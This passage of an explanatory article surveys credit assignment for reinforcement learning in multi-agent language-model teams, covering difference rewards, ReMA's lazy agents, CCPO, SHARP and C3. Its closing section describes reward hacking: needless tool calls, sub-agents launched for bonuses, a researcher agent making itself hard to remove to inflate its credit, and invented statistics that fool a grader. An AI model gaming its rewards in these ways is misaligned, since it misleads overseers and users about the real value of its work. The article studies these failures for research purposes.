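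Long runs have the same problem, even with few agents. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) argues that one final reward provides less information about any single decision as the number of decisions grows. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, has reported teams of up to 300 sub-agents taking 4,000 coordinated steps.

More runs do not always help divide credit. If two checkers would catch the same errors, the score stays the same when only one of them does less work, so training on that score does not discourage it.

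### Canceling out the other agents

Researchers studied this problem in simulated robots and games long before language models worked in teams. In 2001, David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer described difference rewards:

difference reward = team's score − score with the agent's action replaced by a fixed default

If the other 99 agents act the same way in both cases, their contributions cancel out and only the agent's own 2 points remain. As with leave-one-out, subtracting a score that the agent cannot affect doesn't change which action is best for it.

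In 2017, Peter Sunehag and colleagues described what they called the "lazy agent" problem. After one agent learns something useful, a second agent's clumsy early attempts get in the first agent's way and lower the team's score, so the second agent learns to do nothing. To fix this, the researchers trained a network that represents the team's expected score as a sum of values, one for each agent.

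COMA, published in 2018, compares the score for an agent's action with the average score for all the actions it could have taken. A critic, which is a second network trained to predict the team's score, estimates the scores for these alternatives. This works in a video game with a dozen possible moves, but a language model's action is a whole message, and nobody can list every message it might have written.

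### Lazy agents in language-model teams

*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found lazy agents in ReMA, a system for solving mathematics problems. One agent plans and monitors the work, and the other carries out the steps. Both run on the same weights with different prompts and receive the shared reward.

To measure a message's influence, the researchers blocked the model's attention to it and recorded how much the probabilities for the next message changed. Before training, both agents' messages had substantial influence. After training, the second agent's messages had much less, and that agent often sent a blank reply or repeated what the planner had said.

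The laziness lowered accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, only from 75.0% to 74.4%, a difference of three problems. A prompt that discouraged trivial replies raised accuracy to 75.6%. The planner runs on the same model as the other agent and can do the work itself, so the team mostly lost the benefit of a second agent.

Zhang and colleagues blame the way the training formula divides each attempt's update by its number of turns. Suppose two successful attempts begin the same way, but one takes two turns and the other six. Each turn in the short attempt gets half the update, and each turn in the long one gets a sixth. Attempts with blank replies tended to be shorter early in training, so the model learned from them faster.

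This explanation seems incomplete. The paper says that short attempts are also favored when both attempts fail, but dividing by the number of turns should increase the penalty for a short failure as well as the reward for a short success. If short and long attempts succeed equally often, these effects cancel out on average. Removing the division reduced the laziness but did not end it, so the researchers added a reward for messages that influence the next message, averaged over similar messages from other attempts.

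### Scoring the team without one agent

CCPO, which Li and colleagues published in March 2026 alongside SEPO, applies the idea of difference rewards to a thinker and a solver. The solver also attempts each problem without the thinker's notes:

thinker's credit = team's score − solver's score alone

If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the thinker gets +1 when the team is right and the solver working alone is wrong, −1 in the reverse case, and 0 when both are right or both are wrong. A thinker whose notes make no difference therefore earns nothing, whereas a shared reward would give it 1 for every right answer. The solver can't be scored this way, because without it there would be no answer, so its reward combines the team's result with its own solo result.

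The table compares CCPO with a shared reward, both trained with GRPO. AMC23 is another set of competition problems.

| Model | MATH500, shared | MATH500, CCPO | AMC23, shared | AMC23, CCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0% | 61.0% | 20.0% | 35.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.8% | 53.4% | 25.0% | 35.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.4% | 77.6% | 57.5% | 45.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 78.0% | 79.4% | 42.5% | 52.5% |

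Across all five tests, CCPO scored higher in 13 of the 18 comparisons and lower in the other five, including both on AIME25, a harder competition. With a different training method, GSPO, it scored higher in seven comparisons, tied in three and scored lower in five. Each result comes from a single training run, and CCPO used extra computation for the solo attempts. The large differences on AMC23 amount to four to six problems. The gains on MATH500 are small but more consistent.

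CCPO may not reduce noise. Suppose the team solves a problem 60% of the time and the solver alone solves it 50% of the time. The average squared reward, a rough measure of the noise in each update, is 0.60 with the plain score, 0.50 after subtracting the result of a separate solo attempt, and 0.24 after subtracting the team's average, which GRPO already does. The solo result also depends partly on luck, so subtracting it cancels much less noise than in the example with 100 agents. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the noise falls only if the solo result is a good enough basis for comparison. CCPO also reshapes and rescales the differences before training, which may explain some of its gains.

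### A Shapley value in name

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) presents SHARP, which trains a planner that assigns subtasks to workers that have tools such as web search. Each agent's reward is a weighted sum of three parts: whether the team's answer was right, the agent's own credit, and how many of its tool calls were valid.

SHARP's name refers to the Shapley value, and the paper gives the full formula. The credit it actually calculates for a worker is simpler:

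worker's credit = team's result − result with that worker masked out

This is a leave-one-out method, which credits an agent by how much the team's result changes when that agent is removed. For a planner and three workers, it needs the results of four teams, while a Shapley value would need up to 15. Like other leave-one-out methods, it gives two workers zero credit if they find the same essential fact, because the team still has the fact when only one of them is removed.

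In the paper's formula, the planner's credit is proportional to the average of its workers' credits, with negative credits counted as zero. Suppose one worker was essential and got 1, while another spoiled an answer that would have been right and got −1. This part of the planner's reward is then the same as if the second worker had been idle.

On four tests of research questions, a team trained with SHARP averaged 32.56, compared with 30.81 for MATPO, the best earlier method, which uses a shared reward. On one of the tests, MuSiQue, accuracy rose from 47.0% to 47.6% when only the planner received credit, to 48.0% when only the workers did, and to 50.8% when both did.

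After training, 13.0% of the workers were useful by this measure and 4.4% were harmful. Masking any of the remaining 83% made no difference to the result. Many of them may have been unnecessary, but some probably did good work that another worker duplicated.

*A Historical Interaction-Enhanced Shapley Policy Gradient Algorithm for Multi-Agent Credit Assignment* (Ding, Sun and colleagues, 2026) combines the two kinds of reward for simulated robots. It divides half of the team's reward equally and the other half by estimated Shapley values, so that an agent whose contribution is underestimated still gets some reward to learn from. In the report that scored 90, the researcher would receive 31.7, the writer 39.2 and the checker 19.2, compared with 33.3, 48.3 and 8.3 under the Shapley value alone.

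### Replacing one message

C3, which Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, developed, asks whether a message was better than the others its author might have sent. Suppose the overseer wants to assign credit for the researcher's notes:

1. The system restarts the run at the researcher's turn and has the same model write four alternative sets of notes from the same prompt.
2. The writer and the checker finish the report four times from each set.
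3. C3 averages the four scores for each set.
4. Each set's credit is its own average minus the average of the other three.

If the sets of notes average 90, 80, 80 and 70, the first gets 90 − 76.7 = +13.3, where 76.7 is the average of the other three. The second and third get 0, and the last gets −13.3. Training then makes notes like the first set more likely and notes like the last set less likely. C3 leaves a set's own score out of the comparison so that a high score does not raise the average it is compared with.

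Leave-one-out instead compares the team's score with what it scores when the researcher is removed. If the team scores 40 without any notes, the four sets get credits of +50, +40, +40 and +30, so even the worst notes get a large positive credit. These figures help in deciding whether to have a researcher, but not in teaching it to write better notes. Leave-one-out also puts the writer in an unfamiliar situation, and Chen and colleagues prove that the resulting bias does not shrink with more runs.

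The bias shifts the credit for every alternative at the same turn by the same amount, here 40 points, so their ranking stays the same. A training method that compares only these four sets with one another would cancel it out. The bias matters when the overseer compares agents or turns, because the researcher's credit might be 40 points too high and the checker's only 5 points too high.

Chen and colleagues measured the bias at 150 turns in a three-agent mathematics team, where a run scored 1 or 0. The bias had an average size, ignoring sign, of about 0.16. Much of this could be chance, since each estimate came from only a few runs, and positive and negative biases largely offset each other.

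### How many continuations to run

The continuations involve luck, so the credits are noisy. If σ² is the variance of the score when the team continues from the same message, n is the number of alternatives and B is the total number of continuations at that turn, the variance of each credit is

σ²n² / (B(n − 1))

The formula adds the variances of two errors. Suppose scores typically vary by 10 points, so σ² is 100. With four continuations of each of four alternatives, an alternative's own average has a variance of 100/4 = 25. The average of the other three comes from 12 continuations and has a variance of 100/12 = 8.3. The two variances add up to 33.3, which gives a typical error of 5.8 points.

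| Alternatives | Continuations of each | Total continuations | Variance of a credit | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 16 | 25.0 | 5.0 points |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 33.3 | 5.8 points |
| 8 | 2 | 16 | 57.1 | 7.6 points |
| 4 | 16 | 64 | 8.3 | 2.9 points |

With the same total, using fewer alternatives makes the credits less noisy but leaves fewer messages to choose from. In workflows with 2 to 10 turns, Chen and colleagues observed between 0.90 and 1.07 times the noise that the formula predicts.

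Large teams are harder to train, even though the number of agents does not appear in the formula. If the overseer is limited to eight alternatives per problem and the team takes five turns, some turns will have only one alternative and nothing to compare it with. Early messages may also have little effect on the result once many other agents have worked on it. Rankings of the first agent's alternatives based on two separate sets of continuations had a correlation of 0.64 in a chain of two agents and 0.01 in a chain of ten.

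The first agent in the longer chain only restated the problem, so its alternatives may have been almost equally good. Based on Chen and colleagues' figures, raising the correlation to 0.5 would take roughly 65 continuations of each alternative, compared with one or two in the two-agent chain.

C3 was much better than a critic at ranking alternatives in the two-agent chain. The critic was a small language model trained on the results from 400 turns to predict how well each alternative would do. On turns it had not seen, its rankings had a correlation of 0.29 with a reference based on 16 fresh continuations of each alternative. C3 reached 0.69 with four continuations, close to the 0.73 between two such references. The critic still did worse than C3 when trained on four times as much data. However, the critic predicts without running the team, while C3 had already run it 16 times at each of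 those turns. A larger critic might also do better.

### Whether better credit trained a better team

Chen and colleagues then used C3 to train a two-agent team on mathematics problems. They compared C3 with MAGRPO, which uses a shared reward, and MAPPO, which uses a critic.

| Method | MATH500, up to 512 tokens per message | MATH500, up to 2,048 tokens per message |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 88.5% |
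| MAPPO (critic) | 69.3% | 88.9% |
| MAGRPO (shared reward) | 74.5% | 89.0% |
| C3 | 82.8% | 89.5% |

With the shorter limit, C3 beat MAGRPO by 8.3 points on average over five training runs of each method, but with the longer limit it led by only half a point. An untrained team given the longer limit also did better than any team trained under the shorter one. Much of C3's larger lead may therefore come from learning to fit a solution into 512 tokens, which is useful but different from learning to solve harder problems.

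The longer test used one training run per method, and MAGRPO's figure comes from before its training broke down. By the end, its accuracy had fallen to 1.9%. C3's training did not break down. C3 also generated 37% fewer tokens in training than MAPPO because it reuses the beginning of each run. For example, two alternative messages from the first agent, each followed by four from the second, require 10 messages in total, while eight complete runs require 16.

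### When a run cannot be restarted

C3's credits are unbiased only if the trace records everything that affects what happens next. This is easy in a team that solves mathematics problems by passing text along. Once agents use outside tools, Chen and colleagues distinguish three cases:

- If the trace contains a tool's result, the system can supply the same result again after restarting.
- If a tool's result is truly random, the system can draw a new one, which adds noise but no bias.
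- If something affects the run but the system can neither restore it nor draw it again, there is no guarantee that the credit is right.

The researcher's web search can be reproduced if the system saved the pages it found. But if the researcher changed a database in the original run, every alternative continuation starts from the changed database unless the developer restores it. An email to a client cannot be unsent, so the overseer has to simulate such actions during training. Each continuation also needs its own score, which takes little effort when a program can check the answer but much more when a person has to read the report.

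Credit estimated from ordinary logs can be worse than noisy when relevant information is missing from them. Another survey, *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), proves that such logs may not even show whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose the checker opens a source when the server is fast and approves from memory when it is slow, but the log does not record the server's speed. Every report succeeds. The reports it checked against a source might have contained errors that only the source could reveal, so opening sources helped. Or those reports might have been fine anyway, and trying to open a source on the slow server would have made the reports approved from memory miss their deadline. The logs would be identical in both cases.

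Restoring the text does not restore the model's exact state, so the model can produce slightly different probabilities than it would have by continuing the original run. Zhang recommends restarting several runs with nothing changed and measuring how much their results differ. An overseer can then ignore any credit smaller than that difference.

### One model in every role

In the ReMA, SHARP and C3 experiments, all the agents run on the same weights, so rewarding one agent updates the model they all share. Positive credit for the checker's message makes that model more likely to write similar messages when given the checker's prompt and a similar draft.

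When the same model plays every role, training it in one role can also change how it behaves in the others. If short approvals earn the checker high credit, the researcher may start writing shorter notes. If a confident tone helps the writer but hurts the checker, the two updates partly cancel out unless the model learns to tell the roles apart from their prompts. Credit should therefore be assigned to a message in its context, and the overseer should test every role after training, including those whose credit hardly changed.

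Shared weights also speed up learning. If ten researchers work in parallel, a lesson from one copy's notes immediately applies to the other nine.

Agents can learn separately only if they have separate weights. Li and colleagues tested this setup with a team that combined two different models. Training with CCPO beat training on the shared reward on three of the five tests, including a 7.5-point lead on AMC23. It lost by less than a point on the other two.

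### Learning to look useful

Any credit that depends on something other than the final score gives agents something else to pursue. Zhang and colleagues, for example, reward agents for influence, but a confident false claim may change the next message more than a quiet correction does. They combine this with a reward for the right answer, which limits the problem. SHARP's reward for valid tool calls could encourage a worker to make easy, unnecessary calls. Zhang's survey describes planners that launch sub-agents only to earn a bonus for parallel work.

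Even leave-one-out can reward an agent for making itself hard to remove. Suppose the researcher cites sources by number in its notes and keeps the list of sources in a separate message, and the writer copies the numbers into the draft. If the overseer masks the researcher's messages but keeps the draft, the numbers no longer refer to anything and the score drops sharply, so the researcher gets high credit for keeping the list separate. The score without the researcher then depends on what the researcher did, which breaks the condition that makes difference rewards safe. SHARP may have this problem because it preserves the other agents' interactions when it masks a worker. CCPO avoids it by having the solver start again without the thinker's notes.

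Some methods use a model to judge who contributed. In Wang, Zhao and colleagues' *MARS-RA* (2026), a model compares images from two robots' cameras and judges which robot is helping the team more. A statistical method turns these comparisons into a rating for each robot. Wang and colleagues prove that with enough comparisons, the ratings approach the model's underlying assessment, though that assessment may be wrong.

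They also limit what a robot can gain from impressing the judge. Training rewards a rise in the robot's rating, penalises a fall, and sets the rating to zero at the end of the task. If early and late rewards count equally, then by the end of the task the robot loses any reward it gained from looking busy.

C3 rewards a message for impressing colleagues only if the final score rises. But if an invented statistic fools the grader, C3 will correctly credit it with raising the score, and training will teach the researcher to invent more statistics. Training on a shared reward would have the same effect, but more slowly because the reward is noisy.
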